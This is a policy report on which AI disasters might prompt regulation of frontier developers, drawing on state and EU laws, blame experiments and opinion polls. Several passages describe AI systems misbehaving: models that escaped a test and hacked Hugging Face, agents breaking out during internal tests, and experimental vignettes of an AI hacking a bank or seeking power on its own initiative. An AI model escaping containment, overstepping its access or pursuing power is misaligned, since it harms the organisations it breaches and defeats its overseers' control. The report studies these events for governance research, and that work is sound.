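# Which AI disasters would lead to regulation of frontier AI developers

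## How an AI disaster could lead to rules on frontier developers

Frontier developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI disaster is a serious harm to which an AI system contributed, such as deaths, a long blackout or a very large financial loss. Governments have often tightened safety law after accidents, and a bad enough AI accident might lead to stricter regulation of frontier developers, as many people who work on AI policy expect. But several parties usually contribute to a harm that involves AI, and a government can direct new rules at any of them.

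When a pharmacy chain runs a customer assistant on a frontier model, the company that trained the model is the developer, and the chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in a product or service. A thief who talks the assistant into sending him other people's painkillers is a misuser, someone who deliberately uses a model to cause harm, and the patients whose medicine never arrives are the victims. If the assistant gets a dose wrong without anyone misusing it, there is no misuser, and the dispute over fault is between the chain and the developer. A developer that runs its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, is also its deployer.

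After a scandal involving a pharmacy's AI assistant, a legislature could require a pharmacist to check every prescription the assistant handles. This would be an application rule, which covers one use or sector and does not regulate model development. The legislature could instead require developers to test, before release, how easily a stranger can talk a model out of its instructions. This would be frontier-model regulation, which places binding duties, such as testing, incident reporting, release approval or liability, on developers because of what their models can do. Application rules are more familiar. *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a typical one, a draft from the state's Gaming Commission that would bar all gambling licensees from using AI to tailor offers. The duty would fall on the casino or bookmaker, regardless of who trained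 the model.

### Which rules already bind developers

Some regulation of frontier models already exists, and it was passed without a disaster. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, and send risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

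Under California's SB 53, frontier developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, reportable incidents are serious harm caused by tampering with a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that ends in injury or major property damage, and a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards. The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the case. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said the omission was a mistake.

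Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's statute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state by that date, and from then on developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

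Under the Act, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident to which the model materially contributes could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result from specific causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Developers must report much smaller incidents too, including a loss of control that injures one person. The law firm Kilpatrick notes in *From Transparency to Oversight* that the Act does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as such, so the pharmacy chain would have no obligations under it.

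Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which takes effect in 2027. Congress is considering several bills but has enacted none, and President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Its heavier duties cover models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (New York's threshold is ten times higher). Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for these reports. Companies that signed it promise a first report within two days if a model contributes to a serious disruption of critical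 infrastructure, and within ten days of a death. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act with fines and orders to restrict or withdraw a model, which goes well beyond the reporting duties in the two American states.

A disaster could lead to the first binding US federal duties on frontier developers, while California and the European Union, which already have such duties, would more likely tighten them.

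### Five steps from harm to rule

For a disaster to end in a new duty on frontier developers, five things have to happen.

1. The event happens (E).
2. AI's part in it becomes known (K).
3. Blame reaches the developer (B).
4. A ready proposal exists (R).
5. A binding rule passes (L).

A disaster alone is less likely to lead to regulation than people tend to assume. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, imagines that an AI in charge of intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients. In her scenario, the news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital suspects a power cut and another a bad firmware update, lawyers offer explanations that protect their clients, and by the time an investigation finds the cause, much of the public has moved on. Elmore founded the campaign group PauseAI US, so she has good reason to want such an event to lead to regulation,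 but she still expects confusion by default. The new reporting laws should help, though perhaps less than they appear to. Incident reports under New York's RAISE Act are exempt from the state's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026), so the state could learn of a model's role within three days while voters learn nothing from the report.

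Even if everyone agrees that AI was involved in a disaster, rules on its developer may not follow, because people may blame someone else. If a thief stole painkillers from a pharmacy that used a chatbot to guard them, for example, people might be angry only with the thief or the pharmacy.

A ready proposal is one that a legislator can take up in the week after a disaster. One is circulating in New York. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a sequel to the RAISE Act that would give regulators more authority to scrutinise model development, require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limit the computing power that AI companies use. A proposal can still fail at the last step, as Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, did when Newsom vetoed it after the California legislature had passed it.

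The chance that a given kind of event leads to a developer rule within, say, a year is the product of the five:

P(rule) = P(E) × P(K | E) × P(B | E, K) × P(R | E, K, B) × P(L | E, K, B, R)

The bar means "given", so P(B | E, K) is the probability that blame reaches the developer, given that the event has happened and AI's part in it is known. A disaster that kills hundreds gets a more thorough investigation and makes legislators more willing to vote for regulation, so the later factors should be higher after a terrible event than after a minor one. Multiplying five separate guesses that ignore these conditions gives too low an estimate, since even five generous guesses of 80% give only 33%.

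This example uses invented numbers, not real-world estimates, to compare two events. In the first, criminals use a frontier model to rob pharmacies on a large scale. In the second, a developer loses control of its own model during a test, and the model shuts down a group of hospitals.

| Step (all numbers invented) | Criminals use a model to rob pharmacies | A developer's own model shuts down hospitals |
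|---|---|---|
| The event happens this year | 60% | 10% |
| AI's part becomes known | 50% | 90% |
| Blame reaches the developer | 10% | 80% |
| A ready proposal exists | 50% | 50% |
| A binding rule passes | 40% | 40% |
| All five | 0.6% | 1.44% |

The robberies are six times as likely as the hospital shutdown, but the shutdown is more than twice as likely to lead to a rule on developers. Nearly all of the difference comes from how likely the public is to blame the developer. If the probability of blame for the robberies were 24% instead of 10%, the two events would be equally likely to lead to a rule. The robberies would become the more likely source of a rule if the chance of the hospital shutdown fell below about 4% a year.

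I would not lean on the exact figures in any exercise like this, and the formula leaves things out.

The formula covers only rules that follow a disaster, but California and New York both passed laws without one. It also treats each kind of event separately, although several smaller incidents might together weaken opposition to a rule that none would bring about alone.

### The eight criteria for a warning shot

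AI safety advocates use "warning shot" to mean an event that could persuade society to act in time. In August 2026 the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which sets out eight criteria for judging whether an event would have that effect. MIRI wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and the criteria fit that aim. Most of them also fit the five steps.

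The first step is *likely*, the chance that the event happens at all. *Timely* adds that it must happen while there is still time to prevent something worse. The second step, *attribution*, requires people to perceive AI as the cause, though the team adds that AI need not actually have been responsible. The fourth is *response availability*, which means that a well-formed policy exists and has well-placed advocates.

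Three criteria describe the impression that the event makes. It should be *visceral*, so that people notice it, *sudden*, because people adjust to harms that build up slowly, and *unexpected*, because an event that everybody predicted doesn't change minds. These criteria mostly raise the odds of the last step, by alarming voters and legislators, but they also help with the second, because a shocking event attracts more investigators and reporters.

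*Backlash*, by which the team means hostility towards continued AI development, is the hardest criterion to place. It overlaps with blame, but people can blame someone without opposing AI development. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, they may blame the hackers and want more AI for defence, or be furious with one careless developer without wanting to slow the technology down. A halt to superintelligence probably needs backlash, while a reporting duty or a liability rule needs only blame. No criterion on the team's list directly covers who gets blamed.

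The team graded several kinds of event, including AI-caused pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks on infrastructure, as pass, uncertain or fail on each criterion. It left out the criterion of response availability, which depends little on the event. It concluded that quite plausibly no warning shot will ever produce an adequate response, so policymakers should not wait for one.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports that pessimism with the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers still dispute whether a laboratory leak started it, but that possibility did not end the riskiest virus research, which was continuing largely unfettered around the world in August 2025. The essay also cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq. The attacks gave some officials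 the occasion to do what they had already wanted to do. Applied to the five steps, the Iraq case suggests that having a proposal ready can matter more than accurately identifying who was at fault.

Others think incidents do move governments. Political scientists call sudden events that push an issue up the agenda "focusing events". In a reply to Elmore's essay, Stefan Torges argued that warning shots fit what the field knows about shocks and windows of opportunity. His example was the release of ChatGPT, which prompted a burst of policymaking, though he conceded that little of it lasted. Some advocates doubt that regulation requires a disaster. They argue that governments understood the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, and that an AI catastrophe would threaten politicians along with everyone else.

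The Hugging Face incident is more recent evidence for this side. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that within weeks of the hack the company was asking the state to strengthen the law. A company's request falls short of a vote in the legislature, but the incident was far smaller than the disasters that the pessimists grade, and it still changed OpenAI's position.

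## How people divide blame among the misuser, the deployer and the model maker

The blame figures for the pharmacy robberies and the hospital shutdown were guesses, but psychologists and pollsters have begun to collect evidence on how people assign blame. Their findings matter to courts as well as legislatures, because judges and juries often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm.

### Who chose to rob the bank

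*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments. Participants read a short story in which a widely used AI system, after a conversation with a user called Henry Brown, hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank and causes millions of dollars in losses. They then scored each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party's contribution. The parties' scores did not have to add up to 100, so a participant could blame everybody heavily or nobody.

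Carro and Lagnado varied who chose the goal and who chose the means. In one version, Brown chooses both, telling the AI to make money quickly by infiltrating accounts at the bank. In another, he asks only for money, and the AI works out that hacking is the most efficient way to get it. In the most extreme version, he just mentions that he needs funds for a political campaign. The AI decides, unprompted, that money would bring influence, and hacks the bank. About 160 people took part, so each version had a little over 50 readers.

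When Brown ordered the hack, participants rated his blame at 86.7 and the AI's at 47.4. When he asked only for money, they rated the AI's blame at 73.7 and his at 49.7. Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the means made almost no difference (73.2 for the AI and 49.4 for Brown). This is a little surprising, since an AI that seeks power on its own initiative sounds far more alarming than one that takes a vague request too far. Participants seem to have cared whether the AI decided to break the law, but very little about its reasons.

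Participants gave Brown a blame score of 49.4, almost half the maximum, in the version where he only talks about his plans. A middling score may therefore mean little more than that the person appears in the story, so the differences between versions are more informative than the scores themselves.

Carro and Lagnado explain the pattern with a model by the psychologist Mark Alicke, in which people blame whoever they think had control, meaning whoever acted freely, caused the harm, and wanted or expected it. An AI that follows an explicit order seems to have had little freedom to refuse, but people don't make the same allowance for a human. In a further study, the AI ordered Brown to hack the bank and he did it himself. Participants rated his blame at 87, against 47 for an AI given the same order. When the AI asked only for money and Brown thought of the hack, his rating was 94, 20 points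 higher than the AI's for the same decision. In every version in which a person set out to rob the bank, that person received the most blame.

### When the developer skipped or ignored its tests

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI to the scenario. In the version where Brown orders the hack, investigators find that the developer released the system to get ahead of competitors, even though its tests had shown that the system could identify banking infrastructure and suggest ways to attack it. In the other version, Brown asks only for money, and the developer has not run adequate security tests, which experts say could have predicted the failure. Brown has also left the AI unsupervised to go grocery shopping, although the developer expects users to watch the system closely.

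| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI | Blame for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack; no developer in the story | 86.7 | 47.4 | – |
| User asks only for money; no developer in the story | 49.7 | 73.7 | – |
| User orders the hack; developer ignored its test results | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| User asks only for money; developer skipped adequate tests | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |

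When the AI chose the means, participants blamed the developer most, even though the developer expected users to supervise the system, a condition similar to those in many terms of service. (One sentence in the paper's discussion calls the AI more blameworthy, but in the detailed results the developer received more blame, and the difference was statistically significant.) Brown received 13 points less blame than in the version without a developer, although the new story gave him a lapse of his own.

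When Brown ordered the hack, he received the most blame, but the developer scored only 10 points lower. When he asked only for money, the developer scored 46 points higher than he did. Brown's score fell by 51 points between the two cases, while the developer's rose by fewer than five, a change too small to distinguish from chance. In this experiment, then, people blamed the developer about as much when the user was malicious as when he was not.

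That reading has a weakness, because Carro and Lagnado changed two things at once. The developer knew about the danger and released the system anyway when Brown was malicious, but had only failed to look for it when Brown was innocent. Knowing about the danger sounds worse, so it may have kept the developer's score up in the malicious version, where Brown's intent would otherwise have lowered it. The study also had no version with a careful developer, so we cannot tell how much of the 78 or 82 points was for the lapse and how much was for making the AI at all.

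Participants blamed Brown most, but two of their other answers come close to the usual argument for regulating developers. They thought the developer that had seen the test results was better placed to foresee the hack than Brown, who ordered it (80.8 against 71.3). They also thought the loss was fairly likely to have happened without Brown (59 out of 100), but much less likely without the developer's contribution (29). If one criminal is easily replaced by another, a rule on the developer will prevent more harm than a prosecution.

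A final study split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When Brown asked only for money, participants rated the tool's blame at 79.3, the model's at 69.9 and Brown's at 28.2. One company often trains the model while another builds the agent around it, so the agent's builder might take some of the blame that would otherwise fall on the frontier developer. But the story mentioned neither company, and people may judge companies differently from software.

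### What happens to the AI's share of the blame

An AI cannot pay damages or obey a statute, so blame that people place on it matters in law only if it shifts to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that blame goes, using 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each juror judged two of four fictional cases, which involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and an AI that deleted business data. After being taught what legal fault means, the jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI.

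Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Some treated it almost as an independent employee. One gave it 65% for deleting data without asking and saw no separate fault in the company behind it. Others reasoned that the AI could do only what its deployer allowed. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again.

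Three jurors in the manuscript case all began by assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their later answers left out the AI. If a company must answer for its AI, the AI's 15% should go to the deployer, for a total of 55%, and one juror gave exactly that. Another raised the remaining shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the deployer and 41% for the user. The third gave the victim 25%, the deployer 30% and the user 45%, which left the deployer with less fault than before.

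Nguyen and colleagues call the part that misses the deployer "blame leakage" and calculate it as

L = a − ΔD

where a is the AI's original share and ΔD is the change in the deployer's share. For these three jurors the leakage is 0, 8 and 25 percentage points.

Blame leaked to the user, the victim or both in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). It went to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. These include answers from jurors who raised every remaining party's share in proportion, as American courts usually do when one party cannot pay. After the researchers allowed for this scaling, leakage remained in 27% of the answers. The 27% figure better reflects how often jurors actively steered blame away from the deployer, while 73% is closer to how often victims stand to lose money, since they cannot collect from themselves and the user may be unable to pay.

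Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users that handle generative AI carelessly. Under that rule, a victim can collect the whole award from any defendant who is partly at fault. The rule would apply most directly to frontier developers that run their own models.

The same experiment partly fills a gap in Carro and Lagnado's work, which did not include a careful developer. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the kidnapping and weight-loss cases so that the deployer did nothing to cause the harm. Among jurors who judged both cases, 88% of answers put the deployer's fault at exactly zero, even though it had supplied the system and even after the AI had dropped out. But the researchers told the jurors what the deployer had done, and in a real case the two sides would dispute those facts.

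The design does not separate the developer from the deployer, which is a large gap for anyone interested in frontier developers. Nguyen and colleagues reason that the two would settle the split between them by contract, which is sensible if the question is who pays. But a contract won't settle whom voters blame, and a legislature needs to know that to choose between a rule for pharmacies and a rule for AI labs.

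### When nobody can tell who made the mistake

Blame can also fall only on the person working most directly with the machine. A 2019 article by Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to the driver in the crash of an Uber self-driving car, the pilots of Air France flight 447 and the operators at Chernobyl. In Elish's analysis of an autopilot accident, the causes lay in how the pilots and the automation interacted. No certification covered that interaction, so by the terms of its own certification the autopilot had not failed, and only the pilots were left to blame. A hospital nurse might take the blame in the same way for not noticing that a chatbot had recommended an unsafe drug.

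Experiments on office work found a similar pattern. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team that mishandled bank loans, for example by discriminating against applicants. The story did not establish which member was at fault. Participants rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was another person, even when they had to imagine being that human. This seems to be because people see an AI as having less freedom to act on its own.

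This seems to contradict the bank-hacking studies, in which the AI took most of the blame once it had chosen the crime. The results probably differ because of what readers knew. Carro and Lagnado's stories open with investigators who have confirmed what happened and who decided what, while Nyilasy and colleagues left that open. If so, attribution affects whom the public blames for a disaster as well as whether it hears about AI's part. An investigation that establishes only that "AI was involved" may leave a bank clerk or a nurse with the blame, while one that recovers the AI's own decisions could shift it towards the companies. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) suggests keeping logs of what a human operator could see when approving an automated decision.

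Philosophers have worried about the opposite outcome, a "responsibility gap" in which nobody bears the blame. Matthias argued in 2004 that opaque learning systems can make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci later distinguished cases in which nobody deserves blame from those in which nobody can explain a decision or nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the idea, because their participants readily blamed developers even for what an autonomous AI had done. A philosopher could answer that people's readiness to blame a company does not show that the company deserves it, but that readiness is still what matters for predicting regulation.

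### When the builder and the deployer are the same company

Polls ask about cases closer to real events, though in much less detail. After reports that AI systems had broken out during internal testing and entered other organisations' computers, YouGov asked the British public who bears the most responsibility for such incidents. Most (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, and another 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, for a total of 70%. A further 8% chose the government or regulators, 7% chose the company whose systems the AI had breached, and 14% did not know.

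That is a strong result, but the question made blame easy to assign. One firm had both built and deployed the AI, so respondents didn't have to choose between builder and deployer. There was no misuser, and the victim had done little to invite blame. The poll doesn't show how the British would divide the blame if, say, a supermarket's agent built on another company's model had caused the same damage.

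Model makers are harder to blame for harmful political content, because a person usually asked for it and another company usually spread it. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 1,000 American adults ranked four parties by their responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI. Only 12% ranked the platform that carried the content first, while 32% ranked it second, 34% third and 21% last. These figures cover only the platform, so they don't show whether the other 88% mainly blamed the person who made the content or the company behind the model.

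Answers to another question in the same survey lean towards blaming the person. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 45% of respondents disagreed that AI should count as an autonomous speaker, rather than a tool used by humans, when it generates false and harmful political content. About 23% agreed. If people see the AI as a tool, the case resembles the version of the bank story in which Brown gives the order, and Brown was judged most harshly there. But the question also mentioned free speech, so some respondents may only have been refusing legal protection for a chatbot.

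### What moves blame towards the model maker

Who gets the most blame depends most on whether there was a malicious user. In the bank studies, the user's score changed by about 50 points depending on whether he had meant to commit a crime. Nothing else that Carro and Lagnado varied changed anyone's score as much, except swapping the roles of human and AI. This suggests that accidents are more likely than misuse to lead to rules for developers, at least among events of similar size.

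Evidence that the developer skipped tests or ignored the results can shift some of the blame back to the developer. The invented 10% chance that the pharmacy robberies would lead to blame for the developer might be about right if it had behaved normally. If a leaked test report showed that the developer had predicted the robberies and released the model anyway, the chance should be much higher. We can't get that probability from the experiments, because a blame score of 78 doesn't mean a 78% chance of blame. But they suggest that what investigators find in a developer's files could matter as much as what the criminals did.

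When an AI chooses the harmful means by itself, people blame the user less, but that blame does not automatically shift to the developer. People assign some of it to the AI, where it has no legal effect, and Nguyen and colleagues found that when jurors had to reassign that share, they often spread it beyond the deployer. Developers are most exposed to blame when they run the model themselves, because there is then no separate deployer, and often no user, to share it.

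These findings come from small samples. Carro and Lagnado used between 50 and about 160 people per study, and Nguyen and colleagues used 199. Both teams recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and neither sample represents a national electorate, which Verasight (2026) tried to do with a weighted panel. The harms mostly involved money, data and embarrassment, and nobody in the bank story died. Participants also read a settled account of the facts in a few paragraphs, whereas a real disaster would involve company lawyers, conflicting experts and months of uncertainty.

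People can also blame a developer without wanting a new law. They may want the company to compensate victims, want prosecutors to charge its executives under existing law, or switch to another firm's product. None of the experiments asked participants what the government should do. When a misuser is in custody, a trial and a longer sentence may satisfy most voters, even those who would also have given the developer 78 out of 100. YouGov did ask about remedies, and 61% of Britons wanted stricter government regulation of how companies test AI, but it asked about incidents that involved no criminal.

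## Whether AI incidents raise public support for regulation

A disaster could raise support for regulation even among people who blame somebody other than the developer. Researchers have tested this in experiments by showing people a headline, an article or an imagined crisis and comparing their answers with those of people who saw something else. Pollsters have asked about regulation before and after real incidents. An experiment can isolate the effect of what people read, but reading a few paragraphs in an online survey is a weak substitute for living through a disaster. Polls pick up reactions to real events, but they rarely show which event changed people's views because so much happens between one poll and the next.

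### Experiments with alarming news

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, University of Zurich) reports the largest experiments, three studies from February, May and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. All were Americans except 1,500 Britons in the May study. Some read five headlines, each with the article's opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read about AI's current harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the news each group read would differ in subject but not in tone.

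The headlines about human survival made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. Participants still thought present harms more likely, and the headlines had no consistent effect on that worry. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and invited people to sign a petition, but the main article gives results only for how people rated the risks, so it remains unclear whether the added alarm increases support for regulation. The headlines also warned of future dangers, which may move people less than news of an accident.

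A smaller experiment did measure support for regulation. A master's student at the University of Oxford randomly gave some of 1,200 Americans one of three articles on catastrophic AI risk. One was frightening, another described promising efforts to reduce the risk, and the third was frightening at first and hopeful by the end. The frightening article raised the share of readers who gave AI the highest possible risk rating from 2% to 9%. All three raised support for a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest after the article about promising efforts, but the differences between the three articles could have been due to chance.

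The student's analysis suggests why the frightening article didn't raise support for regulation the most overall. Frightened readers were more likely to support regulation, but so were readers who thought it would work, and the hopeful article was better at persuading readers that it would. The frightening article did raise support the most for a six-month pause in AI development. The study used only one article for each emotion, so something else about the articles could explain the results, and its author calls the work highly imperfect. If the pattern is real, support should rise most after a disaster if people have already heard of a rule that sounds like it would have prevented it.

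Positive news about AI can also lower support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidising AI. After an accident, a developer would probably publicise good news about its work, which could weaken support for regulation.

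A pilot study with 42 people is much weaker evidence. The participants came from the Telegram channel of LessWrong, an online forum where many members already worry about AI. About half of them first imagined being the US president on the day that China was preparing to hand its military to a rapidly improving AI, and decided whether to order an attack, which 38% did. Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China over the next century. Those who had imagined the crisis gave estimates 5 to 9 percentage points higher, for example 28% instead of 23% for mutual inspections of AI laboratories. But each group had only about twenty people, and they predicted what governments would do, not what they wanted them to do.

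### Warnings and real incidents

The research firm Engagious happened to test reactions to both warnings about AI and a real incident. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), it ran focus groups in late July 2026 in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to rate a message as they heard it. The message argued for safety rules and cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the next round in August, the full extent of OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face became public, and Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the hack. Participants stopped dismissing catastrophic risk as scaremongering, and many were horrified.

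The size of the effect is unclear because there was no control group and Engagious changed the script in other ways between the rounds, such as dropping a claim that AI makes people dumber and admitting that the risks sounded like science fiction. The effect also seems to have been more on fear than on support for policy, because participants in July had already supported all six proposals in the script, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a catastrophe.

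Most of the August participants had never heard of the Hugging Face hack until Engagious told them about it, so wide news coverage may not be enough to make the public aware of AI's part in an event.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while human extinction had the least in every demographic group. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the well-publicised extinction warnings of 2023 and rose only in late August 2025, when the press was reporting suicides linked to chatbots. Some of the researchers work for advocacy groups, and a message test measures appeal, not votes. Still, the search data suggest that a few deaths people can easily picture may attract more interest in regulation than a much larger danger that is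 hard to imagine.

### What people want a rule to do

A disaster might change the kind of rule people want as well as how many people want one. Researchers often measure such preferences with a conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between two invented options that differ in several features. A computer picks the features at random, so over thousands of choices each feature appears alongside every combination of the others. Researchers can then work out how much that feature alone adds to an option's chances of being chosen.

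In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between imaginary proposals for governing AI in December 2025. Each proposal favoured either innovation or safety, put either the government or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. For example, a participant might have had to choose between national safety rules run by companies and international rules, run by governments, that favoured innovation.

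Proposals that favoured safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals that favoured innovation (roughly 56% against 44%, if the two appeared equally often). This was about four times the gap between government and company control, or between international and national rules. Americans preferred safety and government control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked how much people agreed that "AI requires regulation", and found strong support in all seven countries.

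In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, people who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety. Lundgren and Tallberg draw a comparison with nuclear power, where views on regulation have shifted with prominent events, and expect opinion on AI to change as people experience its effects. They may be right, but they compared worried and relaxed people in the same month, and the two groups may differ in other ways too. The comparison therefore can't show what would happen if an accident made relaxed people worry.

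The type of event may also affect who people want in charge. Participants preferred government control for AI in policing and warfare, but had no clear preference for AI in the workplace. None of the proposals specified whether a rule would bind the developer or the deployer.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied the type of AI incident and measured support for regulation. In the closest study, *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, Abendroth-Dias assigned 1,310 people in the European Union and the United States to descriptions of disinformation, job losses or dangers to children online. The descriptions of disinformation and dangers to children influenced conservatives more than liberals, who already supported regulation more strongly. But the descriptions covered general risks, not incidents with a culprit.

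A better experiment would give each participant one invented news report and randomly vary what happened (a blackout, a near-miss with a virus, a market crash or a hospital shutdown) and who was running the model (its developer, a business customer or a criminal). Every version would have the same number of victims and the same cost, to separate reactions to the type of harm from reactions to its size. A control group would read about an equally bad accident that did not involve AI.

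Participants would then answer separate questions about developer rules and application rules. The researchers might ask whether AI companies should need approval before releasing a model, and whether hospitals should have to keep a person in charge of any AI they use. Answers to a single question about "regulating AI" would not show which kind of rule people support, because someone who wanted only the hospital rule would also say yes.

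An experiment with four events and three operators would have twelve versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 70% to 75% between two types of event, researchers would need about 1,250 participants for each type, or roughly 5,000 plus the control group. That is about half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Testing whether the operator matters more in some events than in others would take many more people. It would also help to measure something that takes participants a little effort. For example, in a study of AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) recorded whether participants signed real petitions on Change.org.

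### Polls before and after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models from several developers broke into other organisations' computer systems. Three American pollsters asked similar questions more than once around the time of these incidents.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March poll of 1,397 adults in which 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI, up from 69% in April 2025. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points either way. If the earlier poll had the same margin, the margin on the difference is about 4.7 points, so the five-point rise is only just larger than chance could easily produce. The rise came before the summer's incidents.

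Quinnipiac University's September follow-up, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March. This general worry seems not to have changed over the summer. The September poll also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development". That figure isn't directly comparable with March's 74%, because the questions were different.

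The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two surveys that asked, in the same words, whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. The share of respondents who chose "too little" was 65.4% in February and March and 67.9% in June and July. Each survey had about 1,300 respondents, and the later one had a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −2.1 to +7.2 points, so there may have been no change.

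Because 1,241 people answered both surveys, the Annenberg researchers could also compare each person's two answers, which removes the noise from interviewing different people. This comparison gave an estimated rise of 3.4 points, but the interval still just included zero. The same surveys did detect an 11.8-point rise in opposition to new data centres near respondents' homes. The second survey ended on 19 July, before the full extent of the Hugging Face hack was public, so it is mostly useful as a baseline.

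Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares polls from December 2025 and October 2026, a period that covers the whole summer. In October, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December, and 12% wanted less. With about a thousand people in each poll, the margin of error on the change would be about 4.4 points, so the rise is probably real.

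| Pollster | Answer | Earlier | Later | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) | +0.5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% (February–March 2026) | 67.9% (June–July 2026) | +0.6 |
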